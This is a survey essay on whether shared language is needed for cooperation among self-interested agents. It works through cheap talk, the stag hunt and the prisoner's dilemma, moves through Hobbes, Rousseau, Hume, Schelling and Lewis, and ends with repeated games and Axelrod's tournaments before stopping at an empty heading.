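# Shared Language and Cooperation among Self-Interested Agents

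## The question and the games used to study it

Philosophers, economists, biologists and computer scientists have studied how self-interested agents come to cooperate. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, an animal, a firm, a state or a computer program. It is self-interested if it takes whatever action brings it the most by its own measure. Such agents cooperate when their joint behaviour leaves all of them better off than if each had acted safely or selfishly alone. Trade is one example. Another is mutual protection, in which each member of a group helps defend any other member who is attacked. Both are hardest to explain in what political philosophers call a state of nature, where agents can produce, steal and fight, and no outside power enforces agreements.

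Three claims about agents in that position are easily confused: that they cannot cooperate without a shared language in which to tell each other what they intend, that a shared language is enough to make them cooperate, and that it makes cooperation more likely. A single case of silent agents who trade or defend each other would refute the first claim, and a single case of agents who talk freely and then fight would refute the second. Neither case would refute the third, which is about rates. Testing it requires comparing similar agents, facing similar stakes, with and without the means to talk.

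"Impossible" is ambiguous, because a cooperative arrangement may be easy to maintain but very hard to reach. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for machines that cooperate, argues that reaching such an arrangement often takes more mutual understanding than maintaining it, since the agents have not yet seen it work. Agents could therefore need language to start cooperating but not to continue.

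### Channels, codes and languages

A channel is any means by which one agent can send another a message, whether or not the other understands it. A shared language is a set of messages whose meanings the sender and receiver both know, and each must also know that the other knows them. For example, a sentry who knows that three flashes of a lamp mean danger, but doubts that the next village knows it, cannot count on the flashes to bring help. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* calls the background that the parties share "common ground" and holds that every signal is meaningless if they share none.

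Shared languages also differ in how much they can express. Scuba divers use a code, a short list of hand signs that each have one precise meaning, while users of American Sign Language, a full language, can combine signs to express things nobody has expressed before. An experiment in which players may press one of two buttons therefore tests a code, and its result may not hold for conversation. The channel also limits communication. Smoke signals carry a few basic messages well but would not work for negotiating a complex legal agreement. Delay can matter as much as capacity. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, so Moscow and Washington afterwards installed a hotline. Better understanding does not always help. In *Correlation through Language Games*, Blume (2025) found conditions under which players with a limited ability to produce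 and understand messages can reach coordinated outcomes that no mixture of the game's ordinary equilibria would give them.

The background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics defines a Nash equilibrium as a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is optimal against the others. So no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Most of the theory concerns cheap talk, meaning messages that do not directly affect anyone's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be verified. A costly signal, by contrast, is an act whose burden makes it worthwhile only for agents of a certain kind, so it reveals their kind. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a firm deciding whether to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and the firm thinks the two equally likely. Both want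 the job to fit. She can tell the firm the truth, and it can believe her, because a lie would put her in the wrong job. Any words would do if the firm understood them, even "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low. Their meaning would rest on a convention, a regularity that each party follows because it expects the others to, even though a different one could have worked.

The same example has a second equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. If the firm ignores whatever Sally says, she has no reason to tell the truth and may as well speak at random, which makes the firm right to ignore her. The firm then always gives her the undemanding job because, with even odds that her ability is high or low, it expects a payoff of 1.5 from that job and 0.5 from the demanding one. If Sally has high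 ability, she gets a payoff of 0 instead of the 2 that honest talk would have brought her.

Dean (2017), in lecture notes also titled *Cheap Talk*, stresses that the standard theory can never rule out such an equilibrium without a further assumption, such as that lying has a cost. Farrell and Rabin think the equilibrium is absurd for people who already share a language. They say real listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems right for English speakers, but less obviously so for agents that have a communication channel and no history of using it.

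### Four jobs a message can do

A message may report private information, as Sally's does. Another of Dean's examples shows how much can depend on this. A hunt succeeds only if every villager joins in. Success is worth 1 to each villager, and each has a private cost of hunting that may be slightly above 1. Suppose there are two villagers, and every cost from 0 to 1.1 is equally likely. A villager whose cost exceeds 1 will never hunt, so the chance that the other villager hunts is at most 1/1.1, or about 0.91. But then a villager whose cost exceeds 0.91 will stay at home too, which lowers the chance to 0.83. This rules out hunting at still lower costs, and so on until the chance falls to zero. In the only equilibrium nobody hunts, even when both costs are tiny.

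If each villager first announces "yes" or "no", there is an equilibrium in which those with costs of at most 1 announce "yes", and everyone hunts if and only if everyone has announced "yes". Two villagers then hunt together about 83 per cent of the time. For players who meet once in this game, the claim of impossibility is true.

Players can also use messages to select one of several equilibria. Farrell and Rabin imagine Susan and Roberto, who want to dine together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Dinner together is worth 3 to each at a good restaurant and 1 at the station. If the station is the customary meeting place, they can meet there by tacit coordination, which means matching one's actions to another's without exchanging messages, but each gets only 1. If Susan tells Roberto which good restaurant she will go to, they can meet there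 and each get 3.

A promise of help against an attacker has a different purpose, which is to bind the speaker. Cheap talk by definition cannot do this, so the promise holds only if something else enforces it, such as a court, the speaker's reputation or the speaker's conscience. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* accordingly treats commitment as a separate capability from communication. Words are still useful for stating the commitment.

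Finally, a message can identify the speaker as a member of a group. A password or an accent does this regardless of what the words mean, as long as outsiders cannot copy it.

Experimenters have drawn up similar lists. *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* (Janssen, Tyson and Lee, 2014) gives five explanations of why groups that share a resource do better when they can talk: members come to understand the situation better, learn who is cooperative, voice commitments, form a group identity, and create and reinforce norms. The first two belong with reporting information, the third with binding, and the fourth with identifying. Norms don't fit neatly into any of the four jobs, but they may be the reason a spoken commitment binds when nobody can enforce it.

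### The stag hunt

Two games recur in the literature because each isolates a different obstacle to cooperation. In both, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as they usually do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* finds some common interest in the vast majority of the 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two actions and rank the four outcomes.

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters choose separately what to hunt. Catching a stag requires both of them, while either can catch hares alone. The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff to the hunter choosing the row, and the second is the partner's.

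| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunt hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If both hunters choose stag, they are in equilibrium, because switching to hare would lower a hunter's payoff from 9 to 8. They are also in equilibrium if both choose hare, because switching to stag would lower a hunter's payoff from 7 to 0. If they choose differently, they are not in equilibrium, because either hunter would gain by switching.

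Which action is better depends on what the hunter expects. Let *p* be the probability that the partner hunts stag. The expected payoffs are:

- stag: 9*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 9*p*
- hare: 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + *p*

Hunting stag is at least as good as hunting hare when 9*p* ≥ 7 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 7/8. The threshold is high because hunting stag beside a hare hunter forfeits 7, while hunting hare beside a stag hunter forfeits only 1. A hunter who thought the other equally likely to hunt stag or hare would expect 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from hare. In a third equilibrium, each hunter hunts stag with probability exactly 7/8, but this is unstable because if either becomes slightly less likely to hunt stag, the other does better with hare.

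Two hunters can thus hunt stag without communicating if they trust each other enough, but each may have no grounds for being seven-eighths sure that the other will hunt stag.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma each player either cooperates or defects, and the payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

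A player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if the partner defects. When the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating yields 3*p* on average and defecting yields 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*. Defecting therefore yields 1 + *p* more, which is at least 1 whatever the partner does. The only equilibrium of the one-shot game, in which the players meet only once, is for both to defect. Each then gets 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

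In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, individual rationality conflicts with mutual benefit, so players are tempted not to cooperate. In the stag hunt, the rational choice depends on what each player believes about the other, and cooperation can fail because the players doubt each other.

### How words that change no payoff could change behaviour

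Adding a round of cheap talk to either game changes none of the payoffs in its table. Farrell and Rabin argue that talk can still affect what players receive indirectly, because listeners respond to it. In the stag hunt, a message that moved the listener's estimate from one half to nine tenths would reverse the listener's best choice.

The listener must decide whether the message should change their estimate at all. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a statement of intent. It is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener believes it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when the speaker means to carry it out. "I will hunt stag" passes the first test, because a speaker who is believed expects the partner to hunt stag and would then earn 9 from hunting stag but 8 from hunting hares. It fails the second, because a hunter who secretly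 means to take hares also prefers a partner who hunts stag, which raises the hunter's payoff from 7 to 8. Honest and dishonest speakers would say the same thing, so the game theorist Robert Aumann concluded in 1990 that an agreement to hunt stag conveys nothing about what the players will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will cooperate" fails both tests, and even a listener who believed it would do better to defect.

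People do not behave quite as this reasoning suggests. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000), students played this stag hunt for ten times the payoffs in the table. Both players hunted stag in 86 per cent of pairings when one first sent the other a written message stating their intent, and in 17 per cent of pairings without messages. In a prisoner's dilemma run the same way (with somewhat different payoffs), 79 per cent of senders announced cooperation, but only 10 per cent of all choices were cooperative. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared messages with observing a partner's previous action and found a similar pattern. Messages worked better in games whose payoffs made them credible, and observation worked better in other games.

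In the results so far, talk helps when players doubt each other but not when they are tempted to defect. Yet Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, starts from the finding that cooperation rises dramatically in one-shot social dilemmas, which include the prisoner's dilemma, when subjects can communicate before they choose. The results may disagree partly because of the medium, since Charness's senders could only mark one of two options on a slip of paper.

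The payoffs in the table may not capture everything the players care about. Farrell and Rabin observe that people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes behave as if each wanted to cooperate provided the other did. Suppose that exploiting a cooperative partner brings a player remorse worth 3 points. The lone defector's payoff falls from 5 to 2, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and cooperating is the better choice whenever the partner is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. The game is now a kind of stag hunt, with a threshold much lower than 7/8, and a message can lead the players to cooperate. Bicchieri attributes the effect of talk to the social norms it invokes, and prefers this explanation to group identity. Pavitt (2018), in *The path to cooperative action during group social dilemmas*, describes communication as working together with norms, group identity and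 trust. If the remorse comes from having broken a promise, the words did change a payoff, so they were not cheap talk in the strict sense. A program that maximises the numbers in the table feels no remorse unless its designers or its training have given it some equivalent.

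## From Hobbes to Lewis, 1651–1969

The claim that people cannot cooperate without language goes back at least to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of the English civil wars. In its fourth chapter, *Of Speech*, he ranked speech above writing and printing as an invention. Without speech, he wrote, there would have been "neither Common-wealth, nor Society, nor Contract, nor Peace" among people, any more than among lions, bears and wolves.

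For Hobbes, speech consists of names and the connections between them. A person can use names privately, as marks that bring back earlier thoughts. When many people use the same names, the names also become signs that show others what the speaker thinks, wants and fears. One of the special uses of speech he lists is to make known "our wills, and purposes" so that we can help one another. He pairs each use with an abuse, in this case lying about one's will, so he already saw that the words people need to arrange help can also deceive.

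### Covenants and signs

Hobbes argues for the claim in the fourteenth chapter, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, roughly as follows.

1. In the state of nature everyone has a right to everything, even to other people's bodies, so nobody is secure.
2. Reason tells each person to give up part of that right, but only if others do the same, since anyone who disarmed alone would become prey.
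3. The transfer must therefore be mutual. Hobbes calls a mutual transfer of rights a contract, and a contract that leaves one or both parties to perform later a covenant.
4. To transfer a right, a person has to signify the transfer, and the other party has to accept it.
5. Animals do not understand our speech, so they can neither accept a right nor transfer one, and nobody can make a covenant with them.

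Hobbes defines a commonwealth as resting on a covenant of everyone with everyone. If creatures without speech cannot make covenants, they cannot form such a commonwealth.

Hobbes's argument is weakest where it moves from signs to speech. He allows that the signs may be "words only, or actions only", and that a contract can be inferred from silence, from a failure to act, or from anything else that sufficiently shows what the person wills. His example is someone who offers a prize for a race. Words about the future, such as this offer, do not normally bind a giver, but by letting the runners start he shows that he means to be bound. On this account, two strangers with no word in common could still lay down their weapons in turn, each watching the other. They could hardly agree on terms that no present action displays, such as a tenth of next year's harvest in return for help if raiders come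 in the spring. Hobbes's argument therefore supports the need for language in agreements that are conditional or concern the distant future, but much less so in agreements that people can act out on the spot.

It also allows simple trade. Hobbes notes that in buying and selling with ready money, each side hands over the thing itself along with the right to it. Neither has to trust the other to perform later, so the exchange needs no covenant.

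### Covenants without the sword

Hobbes did not think speech was enough to secure cooperation. He holds that when two people in the state of nature agree that each will do something later, any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain ambition, greed and anger. He adds that the suspicion must rest on something new, since a fear that did not stop a person from promising cannot excuse them from performing. He also thinks some promises bind even in the state of nature. For example, a prisoner of war who promises a ransom in return for his life must pay it, because the captor has already done his part and the prisoner no longer risks being cheated.

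Hobbes names two things that can strengthen a person's word: fear of the consequences of breaking it, and pride in not needing to break it. He considers such pride too rare to rely on. Before there is a government, only fear of a god can hold people to a covenant of peace, which is why they swear oaths. Once there is a power that can punish anyone who breaks a covenant, the person who must perform first no longer has reasonable grounds to refuse.

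In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, Hobbes puts the conclusion in a phrase: "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". He applies it to mutual protection. A small alliance does not make its members safe, because when numbers are small a few extra fighters on the other side are enough to decide the battle, and that invites attack. How many allies are enough depends on the strength of the enemy. A large crowd without a single direction does no better, since its members disagree about how to use their strength and get in each other's way. Even a united army falls apart after its victory, when its members no longer have an enemy in common. All these people can talk. What they lack is a common power, which Hobbes thinks they can create only by authorising one person or assembly to act for them all. (Economists began to build formal models of this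 kind of conflict in the 1970s.)

Hobbes then considers a counterexample to his position, that bees and ants live together peacefully without speech or government. He gives six reasons why people can't do the same. People compete for honour, and they enjoy what they have only by comparison with what others have. They believe they could run things better than those in charge. They can take offence at things that do them no damage. They have the "art of words", which some use to make good look evil and evil look good. Finally, insects agree by nature, but people agree only by covenant, which is artificial and needs something more to make it last.

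The second of these reasons limits the claim in chapter 4. Hobbes says that the common good of bees does not differ from their private good, so each bee serves the hive by following its own inclination. Speech, then, is necessary for creatures whose interests conflict. Hobbes does grant his insects "some use of voice" to make their desires known, so in the terms used here they have a channel and perhaps a code, but no language.

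### Pettit on language as a cause of conflict

In his remark about the art of words, Hobbes counts speech among the causes of war. Philip Pettit built an interpretation of Hobbes around this idea in *Made with Words* (2008). On his reading, language takes people out of the silence of animal life and into the state of nature, and also gives them the means to leave it.

Alan Nelson and Matthew Priselac lay out the steps in their review of *Made with Words*. The mind that people share with animals learns to expect one event to follow another after seeing this happen several times, but it thinks only of particular things. A name that applies to many similar things makes general thought possible, and with it reasoning, which Hobbes treats as a kind of adding and subtracting of names. People who can reason this way can also picture their future needs and enemies. They can no longer be content with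 enough for today, so they seek power over anyone who might threaten them later.

Words also cause trouble because their meanings shift from speaker to speaker. When a person calls something "good", they mean good for themselves. Hobbes observes in *Of Speech* that what one man calls wisdom another calls fear, and what one calls cruelty another calls justice. Two farmers may each call the same field "mine" and mean opposite things. On Pettit's reading, this is partly why Hobbes thinks people need a sovereign. Besides punishing those who break their promises, the sovereign makes laws that fix the public meaning of such words, so that people can reason from them together.

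If Pettit is right, people who lost speech would be less able to make agreements, but they would also lose some of the fears and ambitions that made agreements necessary, and they might be at peace for that reason. In that case, we could not learn how much speech helps creatures who already have human quarrels by comparing speaking creatures with speechless ones.

S. A. Lloyd (2009), in her review of *Made With Words*, objects that the cure could not work even in principle. If people in the state of nature have no common meanings, they have no shared language in which to make the contract that sets up the sovereign. They would have to agree on what "authorise" and "self-preservation" meant before anyone had the power to settle it. A million people might each pledge to a different contract and never form a union. She sees the same difficulty in the right to resist, which Hobbes says subjects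 always keep when their lives are at stake. The right is worthless if the sovereign decides what counts as danger, but it threatens the whole system if each subject decides.

Hobbes, as Pettit reads him, can partly answer Lloyd's objection. In chapter 4 of *Leviathan*, he limits inconstant meaning to names of things that please or displease us and to metaphors, whose inconstancy is at least obvious. "Field", "spear" and "tomorrow" belong to neither group, so neighbours might use them to arrange a truce long before they agreed about justice. But the contract that founds a commonwealth requires much more than a truce, and there Lloyd's objection seems to me hard to answer.

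### Rousseau's circle

Hobbes avoided the question of where speech came from. He wrote that God taught Adam the first names and that people came up with the rest out of need after the tower of Babel. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), tried to imagine how people could have invented language unaided, and concluded that it was nearly impossible.

Rousseau's first difficulty is explaining why people would have begun to speak. He pictures the earliest people wandering alone in the forest, meeting by chance and parting again, so they had little to say and nobody to say it to. The philosopher Condillac had already offered an account of how people came to agree on signs, but Rousseau objects that it presupposes a kind of society among the inventors. Starting from mothers and children does not help either. The child has more to ask for than the mother has to tell, so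 it would have to invent most of the words, and there would be as many languages as children. The second difficulty is that people need speech to learn to think, but would have needed thought even more to discover speech. The third is that people would seem to need speech to agree on what words mean. Cries and gestures can more or less be understood without such agreement, but an articulate sound stands for an idea only because people have agreed that it does. Rousseau leaves it to others to decide whether society had to exist before language or language before society.

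Rousseau also rejects the premise that made speech so urgent for Hobbes, arguing that people who own nothing and want little have few reasons to fight. Someone driven from one tree goes to another. Theft becomes a serious problem with farming, since nobody would cultivate a field that the first person to come along could strip. Rousseau's speechless people live in peace mostly because they have nothing to do with each other. Since they do not cooperate, their example does not refute the claim that cooperation requires language.

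In a later stage of Rousseau's history, people had begun to notice that others behaved as they did, and they sometimes joined together for as long as a shared need lasted. When they hunted deer, each understood that he had to keep to his post. Rousseau says this cooperation needed a language hardly more refined than that of crows or monkeys, consisting of a few cries, many gestures and some imitative noises.

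Rousseau's deer hunt often failed because a hunter would go after any hare that came within reach, caring little that his companions lost their prey. Rousseau blames lack of foresight, since these people did not think even of the next day. In the stag hunt of game theory, by contrast, a hunter who is sure of the others prefers to stay. A man who gives no weight to tomorrow may prefer a hare now to a share of a deer later, even if he is certain that the others will stay at their posts. A richer language would help him only if it also taught him to look ahead, as language does on Pettit's reading of Hobbes.

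### Hume's rowers and farmers

The Scottish philosopher David Hume offered a way out of the circle fifteen years before Rousseau described it. In Book 3 of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he observes that two men rowing a boat do so by convention, although they have made no promises to each other. Each wants to row if the other does, and each can see and feel what the other is doing. If one changes his stroke, the boat turns and both have a reason to adjust.

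Hume explains respect for property in the same way. People leave each other in possession of their goods because they expect the same in return, and the rule gains force slowly as they repeatedly experience the trouble that comes from breaking it. He adds that languages arise gradually by human conventions without any promise, as did the use of gold and silver as money. If he is right, the first words could have come into use without anyone proposing them or voting on them, because a sound that had once brought help was worth trying again, and others had a reason to respond to it as they had before.

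For Hume, conventions require some communication, because the parties have to express their common interest to one another and each has to know that the other shares it. Their conduct can be enough to express it, as when two men row a boat together.

In *Of the obligation of promises*, a later section of the same book, Hume argues that promises also depend on conventions. Before such conventions existed, he says, strangers to society could not make engagements with each other even if they could read each other's thoughts. He considers what "I promise" could express and rules out a resolution, because it alone imposes no obligation; a desire to do the thing, because people can promise what they do not want to do; and an act of willing the thing itself, because the will acts only in the present and a promise concerns the future. That leaves an act of willing an obligation into existence, which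 Hume thinks no one can do by thought alone.

Mind-readers would know each other's present intentions perfectly, but on Hume's account neither could bind himself to keep them. This bears on whether agents must be able to tell each other their intentions.

Hume uses two farmers to show how cooperation can fail. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if they worked together on each field in turn. But neither cares for the other, and the farmer who receives help today has nothing to gain by returning it, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. Unlike Hume's rowers, the farmers act one after the other, so the one who is helped first can take the benefit and leave. The farmer who would have to help first is in the same position as Hobbes's first performer.

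Hume's remedy also relies on words, but he explains their force differently. Hobbes had looked to a sovereign or a god to punish those who broke their word. For Hume, a person who says "I promise" accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if he doesn't keep the promise. The phrase works because, by convention, people treat it as accepting that penalty, and because they expect to need each other's trust later.

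### Silent trade

In the fifth century BC, the Greek historian Herodotus described what looks like trade with no shared words. Carthaginian merchants, he reports, sailed beyond the Strait of Gibraltar to a part of the African coast, laid out their goods on the beach, went back to their ships and raised smoke. When the inhabitants saw the smoke, they came to the shore, put down some gold and withdrew. The Carthaginians then landed to look at the gold. If they thought it a fair price, they took it and left. If not, they returned to their ships and waited while the inhabitants added more. Neither side cheated. The merchants did not touch the gold until it matched the value of the goods, and the inhabitants did not touch the goods until the merchants had taken the gold.

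The exchange is harder than Hobbes's sale for ready money, because each side in turn leaves its property within the other's reach. Yet the two sides bargain and settle on a price through actions that both understand. Smoke means goods are waiting, and gold left untouched means the offer is too low. So if the story is true, it shows that people can trade without a common language in the ordinary sense, but it does not show that they can trade without signals.

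Herodotus's story of silent trade may well not be true. He reports it as something the Carthaginians say and does not claim to have seen the trade himself. Later writers told similar stories about other places. One of them, the sixth-century traveller Cosmas Indicopleustes, described traders from Aksum, in what is now Ethiopia, exchanging cattle, salt and iron for gold. The historian P. F. de Moraes Farias, in *Silent Trade: Myth and Historical Evidence* (1974), examined the accounts from West Africa and doubted their value as evidence, since many rest on hearsay and later tellers could repeat a story they already knew. Herodotus also does not explain how either side first learned what the smoke and the untouched gold meant. An interpreter or a middleman might have arranged the trade.

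### Focal points and tacit bargaining

A central subject of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the American economist Thomas Schelling, is how people settle on the same arrangement when they cannot discuss it. Schelling asked a group of students when and where they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not arrange a time or place beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal.

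Any place and hour would have worked if both people had chosen them, so the payoffs alone give no reason to prefer Grand Central. It stood out to the students as a traditional place to meet, and each could expect it to stand out to the other. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point. In a simpler case, two players each choose from three blue squares and one red square, and both win a prize if they choose the same one. Most people pick the red square, although all four offer the same prize. Players choosing at random would match a quarter of the time.

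Schelling found that focal points also helped people whose interests partly conflicted, a situation he called tacit bargaining. In one of his puzzles, players A and B each chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, A won $3 and B won $2. If both chose tails, the prizes were reversed, and if their choices differed, neither won anything. Sixteen of 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 in B's position, although B would have won more on tails. A pair drawn at random from these players would match about 58 per cent of the time, only a little more often than if they tossed coins.

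A puzzle with three players gave a much stronger result. Players A, B and C each wrote those three letters in some order. They won prizes only if all three orders matched, with the largest prize for the player whose letter came first. Nine of 12 As, 10 of 12 Bs and 14 of 16 Cs wrote ABC, even though that order gave C the least. At these rates, three players would all write ABC about 55 per cent of the time, whereas players choosing at random would agree on an order less than 3 per cent of the time. When pairs had to divide $100 by writing down separate claims, and got nothing if the claims totalled more than $100, 36 of 40 people claimed exactly $50.

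Judith Mehta and colleagues later replicated these informal experiments under controlled conditions with money at stake. Theorists still disagree about why focal points work. One explanation is that each player predicts what a less reflective partner would do and matches it. Another, from the economist Michael Bacharach, is that players think of themselves as a team and ask what the team should do.

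Schelling thought that enemies bargain tacitly as well. His example was poison gas, which the main armies in Europe did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. "No gas" is a limit both sides can recognise without discussion. "Some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom, which the two sides could have settled only by talking.

The students' success shows that people can coordinate without exchanging messages, but it leaves open whether they could have done so without ever having had a language. The students all read the same instructions in English, knew the alphabet in the same order and had heard of Grand Central. Two agents with no such background would have to find something else that stood out to both of them.

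### Lewis's signalling game

The American philosopher David Lewis combined Hume's account of convention with Schelling's focal points in *Convention* (1969) to answer an objection close to Rousseau's. Philosophers often say that the meanings of words are conventional, but if a convention is an agreement, people would have needed a language to make the first agreement. The philosopher W. V. Quine, who had pressed this difficulty, wrote the foreword and recalled that as a child he had imagined a board of officials sitting round a table to settle the language.

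Lewis replies that conventions do not require agreements. He defines a convention as a regularity in behavior that solves a coordination problem people face repeatedly. Everyone must prefer to conform provided the others do, and all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

He then showed that a code can be a convention of this kind. One of his examples comes from the legend of the American revolutionary Paul Revere. In Henry Wadsworth Longfellow's poem, Revere waits in 1775 for lanterns in a church tower to tell him how British troops are leaving Boston: one if by land and two if by sea. (The real Revere already knew the route and had arranged the lanterns to alert allies across the river in Charlestown.) We can ignore the possibility that the troops stay at home and assume that each route is equally likely. The sexton in the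 tower sees which route the troops take but cannot act on it, while Revere can act but sees only the lanterns. Both want Revere to give the right warning, and each gets a payoff of 1 if he does and 0 if he does not.

The sexton has four possible strategies: one lantern for land and two for sea, the reverse, one lantern whatever happens, or two lanterns whatever happens. Revere also has four: warn of a land attack on seeing one lantern and a sea attack on seeing two, the reverse, always warn of land, or always warn of sea. The table gives the chance of a correct warning for each of the 16 pairs of strategies.

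| Sexton's strategy | One: land; two: sea | One: sea; two: land | Always land | Always sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Land: one; sea: two** | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **Land: two; sea: one** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **Always one** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **Always two** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs of strategies always succeed, and Lewis calls them signalling systems. In one, a single lantern means that the troops are coming by land, and in the other it means that they are coming by sea. Lanterns have no natural connection with either route, so the meaning comes entirely from how the two strategies fit together. Both systems are equilibria because if either man alone switched to another strategy, both would do worse. Each therefore has a reason to conform if he expects the other to.

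Two other pairs always fail because the sexton and Revere use different codes, either of which would work if they shared it. The remaining twelve succeed half the time. Four of these are babbling equilibria, in which the sexton always shows the same number of lanterns and Revere always gives the same warning.

Revere and the sexton could agree on their code beforehand, but Lewis argued that people who could not talk might still arrive at one. If each picked a strategy at random, they would hit on a signalling system in two cases out of 16. They could do better if something made one system stand out, as Grand Central stood out to Schelling's students. Precedent could also make one stand out. Suppose a lookout once happened to show one light during a land attack and the defenders guessed right. If the lookout and the defenders remember this, one light is the obvious signal to show at the next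 land attack, and the defenders have an obvious way to read it. Two lights can then mean an attack by sea. Each success makes the next more likely, without anyone having to say what the lights mean.

Lewis's account breaks the part of Rousseau's circle that concerns agreement, but not the part that concerns thought. Lewis's players must be able to reason about what others expect, and Rousseau doubted that people could do this before they had speech. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied whether much simpler agents could learn a signalling system by trial and error. A code of two signals is also much simpler than a language in which people could draw up Hobbes's covenant.

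A further limit of Lewis's account is that the sexton and Revere always want the same thing, so neither has any reason to deceive the other. Suppose instead that the sexton owned a house by the water and wanted Revere to warn of a sea attack whichever way the troops came. He would then show whichever signal Revere took to mean the sea. If Revere understood this, he would ignore the lanterns, and no signalling system would survive. Lewis explained how creatures with a common interest could come to share a language, but not whether they would believe each other when their interests conflicted, which was Hobbes's worry.

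## Repeated dealings and costly signals, 1971–2005

If Hume's two farmers expected to be neighbours for years, each would have a reason to return the other's help, because he would want help with next year's harvest. From the 1970s, game theorists worked out when the prospect of future dealings is enough to make self-interested players cooperate. Meanwhile, economists and biologists studied how costly signals can win trust without words.

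### Permanent retaliation

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and after each round there is a probability *w* that they will play another. A point in the next round is then worth *w* points now, a point in the round after that is worth *w*², and so on. The same calculation applies if the players are sure to meet again but care less about later payoffs, so in either case *w* is the weight they put on the next round.

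Both players follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. The economist James Friedman analysed threats of this kind in 1971. Against a partner who follows the rule, a player who always cooperates can expect

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)

A player who defects at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later round:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

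Multiplying both totals by 1 − *w* shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, or *w* ≥ 1/2. A player who defects gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. When *w* is 1/2, all the later rounds together count for as much as the present one.

The threat to defect forever is credible, because defecting is the best reply to a partner who will always defect. The players also do not have to speak. But the threat deters only a partner who expects it, and a silent player can reveal it only by carrying it out, which ends cooperation. The argument also fails if the players know which round will be the last. Both will defect in that round whatever happened before, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

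### Axelrod's tournaments

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) described two tournaments he ran to find out which rules do well against a variety of partners. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as above. Each program could see the earlier moves in its match but had no other means of communicating. The simplest of the 14 entries, Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod circulated the results and received 62 entries for a second tournament. Several were attempts to improve on tit for tat, but Rapoport's program, which he resubmitted, won that tournament too.

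Tit for tat punishes less than grim trigger does, so sustaining cooperation with it requires players to care more about the future. An opponent can defect and cooperate in alternate rounds, scoring 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − *w*²). Steady cooperation yields at least as much only when *w* is 2/3 or more.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the entries working and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the runs and a program by Otto Borufsen about 31 per cent, so with different random numbers Axelrod might have announced a different winner. The original entries also suited tit for tat unusually well. Several lesser-known programs did well against a more varied field and when errors disturbed play. The case for wordless cooperation doesn't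 depend on which program came first, however. The 15 programs that had led the original tournament all cooperated in at least 80 per cent of their moves when Knight and colleagues ran them again. (Programs that set prices have since learned to retaliate in a similar way.)

Axelrod also showed how cooperation could start among agents who all defect. When *w* is 0.9, two players who always defect each expect a total of 10 points. A newcomer who plays tit for tat expects 9 against one of them, because it loses the first round, but 30 against another newcomer. A newcomer that has a proportion *p* of its dealings with other newcomers averages 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*), which exceeds 10 when *p* is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. When *w* is 0.5, newcomers need to have more than a fifth of their dealings with each other. A lone newcomer always fails, since it has nobody to cooperate with. Agents can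 therefore begin to cooperate without communicating if those willing to try it meet often enough, although the calculation does not explain how they come to meet.

### Truces in the trenches

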